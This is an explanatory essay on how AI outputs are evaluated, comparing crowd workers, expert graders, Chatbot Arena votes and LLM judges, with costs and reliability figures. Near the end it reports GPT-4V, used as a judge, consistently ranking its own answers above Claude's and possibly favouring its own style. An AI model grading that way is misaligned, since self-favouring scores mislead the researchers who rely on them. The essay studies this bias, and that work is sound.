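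The teachers often disagreed with one another. For the coherence of human-written stories, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, the same as the workers' on their best day. For relevance it was 0.25, against 0.27 on the workers' best day. All four values are far below Caban's minimum of 0.67. Alpha is low partly because most of the human-written stories were good, which left few real differences to agree on. All three raters gave the same coherence score more often when they were teachers (25% of stories) than when they were workers (16.5% or less).

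On the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where quality varied more, agreement was 0.54 among the teachers and 0.10 among the workers. The teachers were more reliable on some questions, but their more consistent advantage was in validity, since their average scores reflected a real difference even where individual teachers disagreed about a story.

Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had disagreed strongly. They resolved about 80% of these disagreements, and in some cases one teacher had made a mistake. Researchers can arrange such a meeting with a few teachers, but it would be hard to do with hundreds of anonymous workers.

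The experiment can't show how much of the teachers' advantage came from their expertise. Each teacher rated 400 stories and said it took 10 to 20 to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two. The teachers had also read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, so they could compare the two from memory, unlike workers who saw only GPT-2's stories. Three certified teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork also rated the human stories as more coherent, 4.55 against 3.99, but they had the same amount of practice and read the stories in the same order. To separate practice from expertise, researchers would need to have some ordinary workers rate all 400 stories as well.

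### Can a well-designed crowd task work?

The best argument for crowds comes from machine translation. In *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2015) designed a task to address several of these problems. Each worker scored 100 translations, one at a time, by moving a slider. To judge accuracy, workers compared each translation with a professional one in the same language, so they didn't need to know the original language.

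To test the worker, the 100 translations included ten damaged copies of others in the set, with several words missing, and ten exact repeats. Graham and colleagues kept a worker's scores only if the damaged copies lost significantly more points than the repeats. This tests whether workers are self-consistent, so it needs no expert answers and doesn't penalize strict workers.

They removed severity by converting each score to

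z = (score − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation

A 60 from a strict worker who averages 50 then counts the same as an 80 from a generous one who averages 70, if their scores are equally spread out. This is fair only because every worker received a similar mix of good and bad systems. Researchers could adjust lecturers' grades in the same way, unless one lecturer had graded only the strongest models.

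Graham and colleagues used this method to repeat part of an official 2012 evaluation, with 12 Spanish-to-English translation systems and 11 English-to-Spanish systems. The rankings were similar to the official ones. With the same number of judgments, the crowd's scores separated 70% of the pairs of Spanish-to-English systems at the usual level of statistical significance, compared with 20% for the official judgments.

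This is good evidence that a filtered crowd can rank whole systems. But in the task on the accuracy of Spanish-to-English translations, only 94 of 319 workers passed the filter. The method also relies on errors cancelling out when scores are averaged over more than a thousand translations per system, so it isn't reliable for deciding whether a single answer deserves a pass. Graham and colleagues say that judging individual sentences would need a different approach.

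The official results were a weak standard too. The judges in these evaluations were typically translation researchers rather than professional translators, and in 2012 their agreement was low (kappa 0.33). Workers who shared a mistaken preference could also separate more systems, so separating more of them doesn't prove that the order is right.

### Better translations, harder judgments

The systems of 2012 made many obvious mistakes. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with much better systems from 2020. Paid workers and professional translators scored the same translations of news articles on a scale from 0 to 6. The English-to-German translations included three by humans, one of them a paraphrase in deliberately unusual wording.

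| English-to-German translation | Paid workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary human translations | 5.31 and 5.20 | 5.16 and 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers gave every translation a score of about 5. The professionals' scores covered a range four times as wide and placed all three human translations above every machine translation. The workers ranked the human paraphrase below two of the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A similar preference would be a serious fault in an exam grader, who has to recognise a correct answer even when its wording is very different from the reference.

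Each segment received three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd. The extra ratings made the professionals' averages more precise, but they can't explain the much wider gaps, since averaging reduces random error without pushing the scores of good and bad translations further apart.

Another group of professional translators marked every error in the translations and rated its severity. A major error counted for 5 penalty points and most minor errors for 1. Their ranking of the systems mostly matched that of the professionals who gave simple scores, so expertise seems to have mattered more than the detailed method. Freitag and colleagues still recommend marking errors when systems are close in quality.

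The official 2020 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation is an even harder test for crowd-sourced evaluation, because it used a method much like Graham and colleagues'. Workers compared each translation with a reference on a 100-point scale, and the organisers removed ratings from workers who failed quality checks. The remaining workers ranked a professional human translation last of the nine they rated, while professional raters ranked it above every machine translation. The reference may partly explain the low ranking, since a good translation with different wording can look wrong beside it.

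*Attaining the Unattainable?*, a 2018 paper on claims that machines translate as well as people, cites a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. Quality control can also exclude much of the data. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that only about 46% of the crowd's judgments in the 2019 official evaluation came from workers who passed quality control.

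Crowd-sourced evaluation can therefore be good enough while the differences between systems are obvious, but not once the systems improve. Flaws in exam answers have probably become harder to spot in the same way, from SciEx, where some models got stuck in loops, to long proofs with a single weak step.

### Screened panels

Researchers can screen crd workers before collecting ratings, instead of discarding bad ratings afterwards. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers for a summary evaluation task. The workers studied six criteria and rated three summaries. As an attention check, they also had to follow a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 failed to do. Only 26 did well enough to continue, and 12 of those finished a further ten tasks.

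These 12 then received a longer job, judging how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Screening clearly made the ratings more consistent. The eight who completed the job had an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers. Dropping the unscreened workers who had worked too fast or done fewer than three tasks barely changed the lower figure.

Screening may not have made the workers' scores more correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. The experts' own alpha was 0.52. On the same task, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

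The result is too uncertain to show that the workers were wrong. However, they may have agreed because they all used the same shortcut, such as looking for shared words, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a test of correctness to the screening.

### Workers who use AI

GPT-4's good result suggests another problem, since a worker can get a plausible rating from a chatbot without reading anything. Researchers worried about automated ratings well before ChatGPT. Graham and colleagues displayed translations as images so that a program couldn't copy the text, and Zhang and colleagues cite research that found bots on Mechanical Turk.

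Those precautions are weak against current models. Many can read images, and they can follow instructions used as attention checks. Limiting how fast workers can answer doesn't help much either, because a worker can paste the text into a model and wait a minute before submitting the answer.

If crowd workers used the same chatbot to grade answers, they would give nearly the same scores, so researchers could learn little about the workers from high agreement. The workers' ratings might even be closer to the experts', but the researchers would be using an LLM judge without knowing which model it was or what instructions it received. If they used these ratings to test another LLM judge, they would partly be measuring how well two models agree.

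The experiments with stories and translations took place before ChatGPT existed, so their results don't reflect paid raters using chatbots to grade. Zhang and colleagues screened raters for skill, attention and stamina, but not for AI use. These studies therefore don't show how common the practice is among paid raters today. Lecturers can also hand their grading to a chatbot, but researchers usually know who they are and can ask them to explain a score.

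### What experts look for in long answers

Xu and colleagues examined the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers and justify each choice. Then they compared 50 of these justifications with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project.

The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 workers. The workers relied more on whether an answer was concise or specific, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups cared equally about whether the answer was easy to understand.

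In one case, the question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert chose the answer with two causes over the one with a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. Someone without that knowledge can compare the two answers but won't notice what both leave out.

The counts probably exaggerate the difference. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left room to mention more. The crowd workers also had a set of source documents and tended to check claims against them. Still, the pattern fits the translation results, where crowd workers missed much of what professionals saw.

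Experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues argue that this disagreement isn't necessarily a failure by either expert, because one may reasonably value completeness more and the other clarity. A mark scheme sets how much each quality counts in advance, whereas raters who are asked only which answer is better must decide that themselves.

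### Voting in Chatbot Arena

In the largest crowd-sourced evaluation, the public website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a user types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the first nine months. They chose votes over scores because they couldn't expect so many people to share one grading standard.

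The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Each model m has a strength ξ<sub>m</sub>, and the probability that users prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>ξ<sub>B</sub> − ξ<sub>A</sub></sup>)

If model A's strength is 0.4 higher than model B's, A should win about 60% of the time. The program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that have rarely been compared directly by using their results against other models.

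To check the users' votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 contests from each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each contest, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the users 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues describe as high.

But GPT-4-Turbo took part in every contest and won most of them, so two judges who usually voted for it would often agree by chance. The last column estimates this chance agreement from the share of contests each judge gave to GPT-4-Turbo, ignoring ties.

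| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Users and first student | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Users and second student | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Both students | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and first student | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and second student | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Both students | 79.4% | 76% |

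By this estimate, kappa between users and students ranges from about −0.1 to 0.4, and between the two students it is 0.5 for one pairing and 0.2 for the other. A single user's vote is therefore a poor predictor of a careful judge's verdict, although the students didn't always agree closely with each other either. The students weren't specialists in the topics users asked about, so the comparison mainly tested careful reading and fact-checking.

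Unreliable votes can still produce a good ranking. Suppose that careful voters would prefer a model to its rival 70% of the time, but 40% of voters choose at random. The model then wins 62% of the votes on average, so with enough votes it comes out ahead. Random votes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. However, a preference that most voters share, such as a liking for long and neatly formatted answers, can change the order, and collecting more votes does not correct it.

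### Critics of Arena

The data company Surge AI argues that such tastes dominate the site. Its staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they checked, including some in which the winning answer contained invented facts. But even careful people would often disagree, since a user can vote in four ways. Surge AI also describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for the leaderboard, that answered simple questions with bullet points, bold text and emojis. The company has a commercial reason to criticise Arena, because it runs its own leaderboard with expert graders.

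In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise the voters less than the site's treatment of companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and that a few large companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

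The same companies also received much more data about what users ask and prefer. In an experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

Arena responded that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it publishes results only for models the public can use. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first replies avoided the main point, that companies could pick the best of many attempts. Collecting fresh votes after a model's release would remove the part of its score due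 to luck, but the company would still have chosen the variant that best suited Arena's voters.

The top places can also depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing 28 of 29,845 votes was enough to change the leader in Vision Arena, a related site for questions about images. On MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert raters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, a share about 30 times as large. The researchers think the careful questions and expert raters explain the difference, but a wider gap between the two best models would also make the leader harder to change. A ranking whose leader changes easily may have two equally good models at the top.

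### What votes and grades measure

Crowd votes measure something different from expert grades, though critics often treat them as bad grades. The voter also wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted and whether the answer helped. Chiang and colleagues collected prompts in more than 100 languages, on subjects from poetry to programming, a range no group of lecturers could match. A correct answer that the user can't follow may lose the vote even if an examiner would give it full points, and being hard to follow is a real fault in a chatbot.

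A lecturer's grade mainly reflects how correct and complete an answer is. Voters often can't judge this, since many of them ask a question because they don't know the answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes preference leaderboards as measures of how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. That is too dismissive for a request such as a travel plan, where the user's opinion matters most, but the worry is reasonable for a mathematical proof.

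Replacing crowd voters with experts solves only part of the problem. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a 2026 study of how to test benchmarks for long answers, found that experts' overall preferences were useful for comparing systems but not for judging single answers or separate qualities such as relevance. Those judgments require someone to score the specific quality being judged.

One clear advantage of votes over scores is that they seem to stay stable over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that users often judged in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

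The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. Voters' standards for an acceptable answer rose, probably because they had become used to better models, but their preference between the two models did not change.

Lecturers give absolute scores, so their standards could rise in the same way. A lecturer who gave an answer 7 points in 2024 might give it 5 after two years of reading better ones, and a new model would then seem to have improved less than it had. A mark scheme should limit this. A benchmark that runs for several years could also mix some of the old answers in with the new ones in each round of grading. If the old answers lose points, the lecturers have become stricter, and the researchers can correct the new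 grades.

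## What does expert grading cost compared with a crowd?

Experts can cost less than twice as much as a crowd if the texts are short and many people are qualified to judge them. Karpinska and colleagues bought three ratings for each of 200 short stories. They paid $144 for ratings from Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 for ratings from English teachers they knew, and $262.50 for ratings from teachers they hired on Upwork.

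The crowd workers earned $0.20 per rating, so 600 ratings cost $120. The remaining $24 of the $144 total is probably Amazon's fee, since it is exactly 20% of $120. The three teachers the researchers knew received $125 each for rating 400 stories, a total of $375, or $187.50 for 200 stories. The Upwork teachers received $175 each, or $262.50 for 200 stories by the same calculation.

Discarding careless work makes the crowd more expensive. If researchers threw out the roughly 42% of ratings that came from hurried workers and bought replacements from a similar mix of workers, 600 usable ratings would cost about $248, more than the first group of teachers cost and nearly as much as the second.

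The prices were close mainly because the hourly pay was close. Karpinska and colleagues set the crowd's pay to be at least $14 an hour and report that the expert teachers averaged about $20. The stories were also short enough that the teachers spent less than a minute and a half on each, on average. Someone who can check a proof about algorithms usually earns much more than $20 an hour and needs much longer for each one.

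### What specialist graders earn

AI companies hire many of their graders through online platforms. Angelo (2026) reports in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* that one company, Mercor, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and paid them $86 an hour on average. The contractors use detailed rubrics to grade how well AI systems do tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Advertised rates ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. In November 2026, Mercor gave its average rate as $90.

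Offers for academic subjects are similar. Mercor's *Economics Expert (PhD)* advertises $65 to $90 an hour for writing economics problems and evaluating AI answers to them. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was also $90, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. But rates vary widely between platforms. For law, medicine and finance, one platform's median was $300 and another's was $24. These figures cover AI training work in general, not only grading, and the platforms presumably charge their clients more than they pay the experts.

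Exam boards pay less. College Board's *Become an AP Reader* (2025) offers educators $30 an hour, including training time, to grade Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. In England, NFER's *National Reference Test 2026* offers £1.80 to £2.50 per script, so a marker who takes ten minutes per script would earn about £11 to £15 an hour. Paying per script rewards speed, as paying per task does on Mechanical Turk, but NFER trains its markers, makes them pass a standardisation exercise and checks their work throughout.

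Pay also depends on the country. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice in China, paid $15 an hour to two reviewers with master's degrees in law and $7 to the undergraduates who drafted the questions. Researchers can save money by hiring abroad for a mathematics benchmark, but not easily for an exam on American contract law.

### A formula for the cost

The cost of grading is

cost = N × k × (m / 60) × w + F

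where N is the number of answers, k the number of graders per answer, m the minutes per answer, w the hourly pay, and F the cost of recruitment and standardisation.

Dinh and colleagues report neither the cost nor the duration of the grading for SciEx, so the minutes here are an assumption. At three minutes per answer, the costs without F would be:

| Work | Hours | At $30 an hour | At $90 an hour |
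|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 answers, one grader | 56 | $1,680 | $5,040 |
| 1,120 answers, two graders | 112 | $3,360 | $10,080 |
| New model with 160 answers, one grader | 8 | $240 | $720 |
| New model with 160 answers, two graders | 16 | $480 | $1,440 |

Three minutes may be enough to grade a definition, but probably not a long proof. If the average were ten minutes per answer, one grader would need 187 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $90 an hour.

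A crowd would be cheaper, but by less than the difference in hourly pay suggests. Suppose crowd workers also take three minutes per answer and earn $14 an hour, with a 20% platform fee. Three ratings of each answer would then cost about $2,800. If researchers had to replace 42% of the ratings, the cost would rise to about $4,900, almost as much as one specialist at $90 an hour. Most of the crowd workers also couldn't check the proofs.

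Lecturers who grade as part of their job may cost a research project no money, but the grading takes time from their teaching and research. Dinh and colleagues thank 22 lecturers for helping to create the dataset. If all 22 had shared the 56 hours equally, each would have spent about two and a half hours, which is a modest amount to ask for once. Finding and coordinating that many willing people may well have been harder than the grading itself.

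### Longer answers

Grading takes longer when the grader also has to read background material. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, estimated how long it would take to judge two programs that summarise news. For each topic, a judge would need about 25 minutes to read or skim ten articles and 5 minutes to assess each 100-word summary. With 30 topics, that gives

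30 × (25 + 2 × 5) = 1,050 minutes, or 17.5 hours

The summaries account for only 5 of these hours. A third program would therefore add 2.5 hours if the judge assessed it at the same time as the others, but up to 15 hours if it arrived months later and the judge had to read the articles again.

Gillick and Liu's crowd evaluation cost $55. It covered eight programs and 44 topics, with two ratings per summary at $0.07 each plus Amazon's commission. By their time estimates, one expert would have needed almost 48 hours to judge the same summaries once. Much of the saving came from showing the workers two reference summaries instead of the articles. The workers gave the highest score for overall quality to a simple program that copied the opening sentences of the newest article. The experts had ranked that program sixth of eight. When Gillick and Liu offered $0.10 per rating, they had to reject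 more work than at $0.07, perhaps because the higher rate attracted people who cared mostly about the money.

Judging professional work is far more expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The first time an expert graded a particular task, it took 109 minutes, which would cost $86 at the median US wages for these occupations. That is about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional took to do the task.

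For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour each and $47 an hour, the rate implied by the $86 figure, grading one model would cost about $93,000. The true cost could be lower, because experts sometimes ranked several pieces of work together, or higher, because the comparisons took more than an hour and, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, such experienced people probably cost more than the median wage.

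Even with that much time, the experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 71%, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random without ties would reach 50%. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the automated grader as a cheaper option but still recommend human experts.

The amount of feedback researchers request also affects the cost. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, experts scored each answer on many separate criteria and wrote a reason for every score. They spent 3.1 minutes on each criterion and 50 minutes on a whole answer. The project took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, at an average wage of only $10.73 an hour. At $90 an hour, it would have cost $2.2 million. Collecting a single number per answer, as SciEx did, is much cheaper.

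Graders may also need to solve a task themselves before they can judge other answers to it. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* offers professionals $60 to $80 an hour to solve a task and then rank, score and comment on five models' attempts at it. Solving the task takes 3 to 10 hours, and the evaluation takes about 2 more. Lecturers who grade their own exam questions have already worked out the solutions.

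The table compares the time and pay for a single judgment, leaving out the time to solve the task first.

| What the expert judged | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short story, Karpinska and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.5 | $0.31 to $0.44 |
| Model's attempt at a business task, Mercor | About 24 | $24 to $32 |
| Chatbot answer with written reasons, *Eye of Judgement* | 50 | About $9 |
| Professional work seen for the first time, Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 | $86 |

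### Paying again for each new model

Each new model's answers need new expert grades, so researchers have to ask the lecturers again. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) calls proof grading a "recurring cost" of evaluating models. With one grader spending three minutes on each answer, a benchmark like SciEx that added one model a month would need 96 hours of grading a year, compared with 56 hours for the original seven models.

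A crowd can grade a new model faster than experts can. Lecturers have to find time between teaching and their own exams, and some will have left the university by the time the next model comes out. Arena's users vote for free, so the site only has to add the model and wait for votes. Researchers have to pay crowd workers for each round of grading, but they can post a task and get many people working on it at once. An LLM judge can start immediately and costs little. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used one to make 2,304 evaluations of research reports for $629.

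Standardisation makes small rounds of grading especially inefficient. Suppose a benchmark has ten exams with two lecturers each, and every lecturer spends an hour practising before each round. The practice takes 20 hours, while grading one new model takes only 16. Grading twelve models a year in separate rounds would take 432 hours, while grading them in four rounds of three would take 272. However, some models would then wait up to three months for a grade, and their developers may have replaced them by then.

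### More questions or a second grader?

With a fixed budget, researchers can have one lecturer grade many questions or two lecturers grade half as many. A second grader makes each grade more reliable, but a larger exam gives a better sample of what the model can do.

Suppose the budget allows 80 gradings per model, which take 4 hours at three minutes each. All scores are out of 100, and a model's true score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. The lecturers' severity has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the residual error in each grade has one of 15. If q is the number of questions and k lecturers grade every answer, the variance of the error in a model's average score is

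30²/q + 15²/(kq) + 5²/k

Severity cancels out of a comparison between two models if the same lecturer grades both answers to each question. The table assumes that the true gap between the models also varies between questions, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Use of 80 gradings per model | Typical error in one model's score | Typical error in the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, one lecturer grades all | 6.3 | 4.1 |
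| 40 questions, two lecturers grade all | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 80 questions, two lecturers grade half each | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 70 questions, as above, but both grade 10 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

For ranking models, grading more questions is better than grading each question more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found, using real ratings, that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

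A second lecturer is more useful when comparing a model with a pass mark, because severity no longer cancels out. Dividing the questions between the two lecturers reduces the effect of severity as much as having both grade every answer, and it lets them cover twice as many questions. Having both grade 10 of the questions barely reduces precision and lets researchers measure how closely the lecturers agree, though only roughly because the sample is so small.

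Researchers should divide the grading by question rather than by model. If one lecturer graded Claude and another graded GPT-4V, any difference in how strictly they grade would affect the measured gap between the models. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that giving each group of raters a different batch of items increases variance, so researchers need a larger budget to detect the same difference.

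Someone also has to write any extra questions, along with their reference answers and mark schemes. If each question takes half an hour, 40 more take 20 hours. But researchers do this work only once, and they can use the same questions for every later model. Using past university exams, as SciEx did, avoids most of this work.

Having a second grader for every answer is the better choice when individual grades matter, such as when researchers test an LLM judge answer by answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to study how best to compare two models with human judgments. More ratings per item helped most when the models were compared by their average distance from the human ratings, while more items helped most when they were compared by the number of items on which each came closer to those ratings.

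Telling two similar models apart can take far more expert ratings than most benchmark budgets could cover. In the simulations, even with 1,000 items, the average distance did not show a significant difference until each item had at least 25 raters. At three minutes per rating and $90 an hour, those 25,000 ratings would cost $112,500.

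## Can a language model replace the lecturer as grader?

A language model can already do much of the routine grading for a benchmark, but researchers still need experts to write the mark scheme and to check a sample of the grades. The model's grades are usually good enough to rank a varied group of examinees over a whole exam, but they are much less reliable for a single answer.

### How an LLM judge works

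For SciEx, Dinh and colleagues told each LLM judge that it was a university professor and gave it the question, the examinee's answer and the maximum points. The judge had to explain its reasoning before giving a score.

Half of the prompts also included the lecturer's reference answer. A prompt could also contain one or two graded examples, each with a question, another examinee's answer and the lecturer's score. The examples came from the same question, another question in the same exam, or a different exam. Examples from the same question are the most relevant, but they require a lecturer to grade some answers to every question first. Using one or two examples from each of the three sources gives six variants, and using no examples gives a seventh, so each judge had seven prompts with reference answers and seven without.

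Researchers test a judge by having it grade answers that experts have already graded, then comparing the scores. The table shows the range of correlations between judge and lecturer scores over the 14 prompts.

| Judge | Whole exams | Single text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.344 to 0.620 | 0.232 to 0.398 |
| Llama 3 | 0.649 to 0.883 | 0.452 to 0.672 |
| GPT-4V | 0.886 to 0.948 | 0.605 to 0.727 |

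Mixtral and Llama 3 could not see images, which put them at a disadvantage on whole exams.

### The best of 14 prompts

Dinh and colleagues give a correlation of 0.948 as their main result and mention that it came from the best setting. GPT-4V's average over the 14 prompts was 0.911. The best of many results is partly due to luck, as with the 27 variants that Meta tested on Arena. Given the standard deviation of about 0.019 in these results, the luckiest of 14 equally good prompts would typically reach about 0.94. Anyone who uses the winning prompt on new exams should therefore expect a correlation closer to 0.91.

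The prompt that did best on single text-only questions came second to last on whole exams, with a correlation of 0.888. Its poor results on questions with images may explain part of this, but there are only 33 such questions. A fairer test would choose the prompt using some exams and report its correlation on others.

### Why whole exams are easier to grade

GPT-4V did better on whole exams mainly because errors on different questions partly cancel in the total, while real differences between scripts add up.

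Suppose that an exam has 15 equally weighted questions, about the average in SciEx. The true scores for single answers have a variance of 0.7, of which 0.3 comes from differences between scripts and 0.4 from variation within a script. The lecturer and the judge each add an independent error with a variance of 0.3. Their scores for single answers then have a correlation of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.70. For the average over the exam, it is

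(0.3 + 0.4/15) / (0.3 + 0.4/15 + 0.3/15) = 0.94

The judge grades each answer as badly as before. The high correlation also depends on having very different examinees, as SciEx did. If the variance between scripts were 0.05 instead of 0.3, as it might be among similar models, the exam-level correlation would be only 0.79.

Some errors affect every answer in a script, so they don't cancel out. If a sixth of the judge's error variance came from a bias for or against an examinee's style, the correlation for whole scripts would fall from 0.94 to 0.88, although the correlation for single answers would still be 0.70.

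GPT-4V seems to have made errors of this kind. Its average grades for five of the seven models were within 3 percentage points of the lecturers', but it gave Qwen 42.0% instead of 35.4% and GPT-3.5 38.0% instead of 32.8%. The lecturers graded Mixtral 5.7 points above Qwen, while GPT-4V graded Qwen 3.8 points above Mixtral. This 9.5-point change is a large error for anyone choosing between the two models. Dinh and colleagues still consider the two rankings nearly identical, because only Mixtral and Qwen swapped places.

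### What misleads a judge

Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude. The lecturers scored Claude only 1.2 points higher, which is too small a gap to show that GPT-4V was wrong. But GPT-4V's grades correlated less with the lecturers' on Claude's answers (0.48) than on its own (0.61) or on those of Llava, the weakest examinee (0.81). GPT-4V may have given higher scores to answers in its own style, or missed errors that it would have made itself. A reference answer helps with the second problem because the judge no longer has to solve the question alone.

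Mixtral graded too generously. Without a reference answer or examples, it gave full points to about two-thirds of the answers, compared with 19% for Llama 3 and 15% for GPT-4V. The lecturers had given full points to fewer than one in five of the answers that Mixtral scored as perfect. Adding the reference answer reduced Mixtral's share of full scores to 37%, and also adding an example from the same question reduced it to 27%.

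Graded examples in the prompt can also skew a model's scores. When the prompt included one graded answer to the same question but no reference answer, Mixtral and GPT-4V repeated the example's score 25% of the time, and Llama 3 did so 13% of the time. Some of these matches may be coincidence, since two answers to a question can deserve the same score.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of LLM judges, describes two other biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in a pair, and verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Most of the judges in the study favoured the first answer. Position bias matters less when the judge scores one answer at a time, but verbosity bias could affect any exam.

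Later judges are less biased, but some bias remains. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found an average bias rate of 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 10% to 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. For length bias alone, o4-mini's rate was still 30.5%. Newer models have replaced all four.

### Better than a second examiner?

The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 student answers to 328 questions from mock GCSEs. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. In mathematics, 44% of the answers included handwriting, which the models had to read from an image.

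Each model received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, and returned a single number. Fox and colleagues kept the models' reasoning at its lowest setting. They measured agreement using weighted kappa, giving more weight to questions worth more marks. For each model, they averaged its agreement with each examiner.

| Subject | Best model | Model and examiner | Two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
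| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Fox and colleagues chose the best model for each subject after seeing the results, which makes its lead look slightly larger. But most of the other models also agreed with the examiners about as well as the examiners agreed with each other, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole result. The English result rests on only eight questions. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which supplied the mock exams and would presumably benefit from cheap automatic marking. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, and the cheaper models often did as well as the expensive ones.

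On the English essays, the models differed mainly in severity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest. This is a fairly mild fault, because a consistent bias is easier to correct than erratic grading.

The language of the answers can also affect how closely a model's grades match human ones. HEP Journals' *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Exams with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o graded 1,016 students' answers from Finland's national school-leaving exam. On a scale from 0 to 15, 75% of its scores were within 2 points of the official grade. When the researchers translated the answers into English, this rose to 85%.

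### A study with the opposite result

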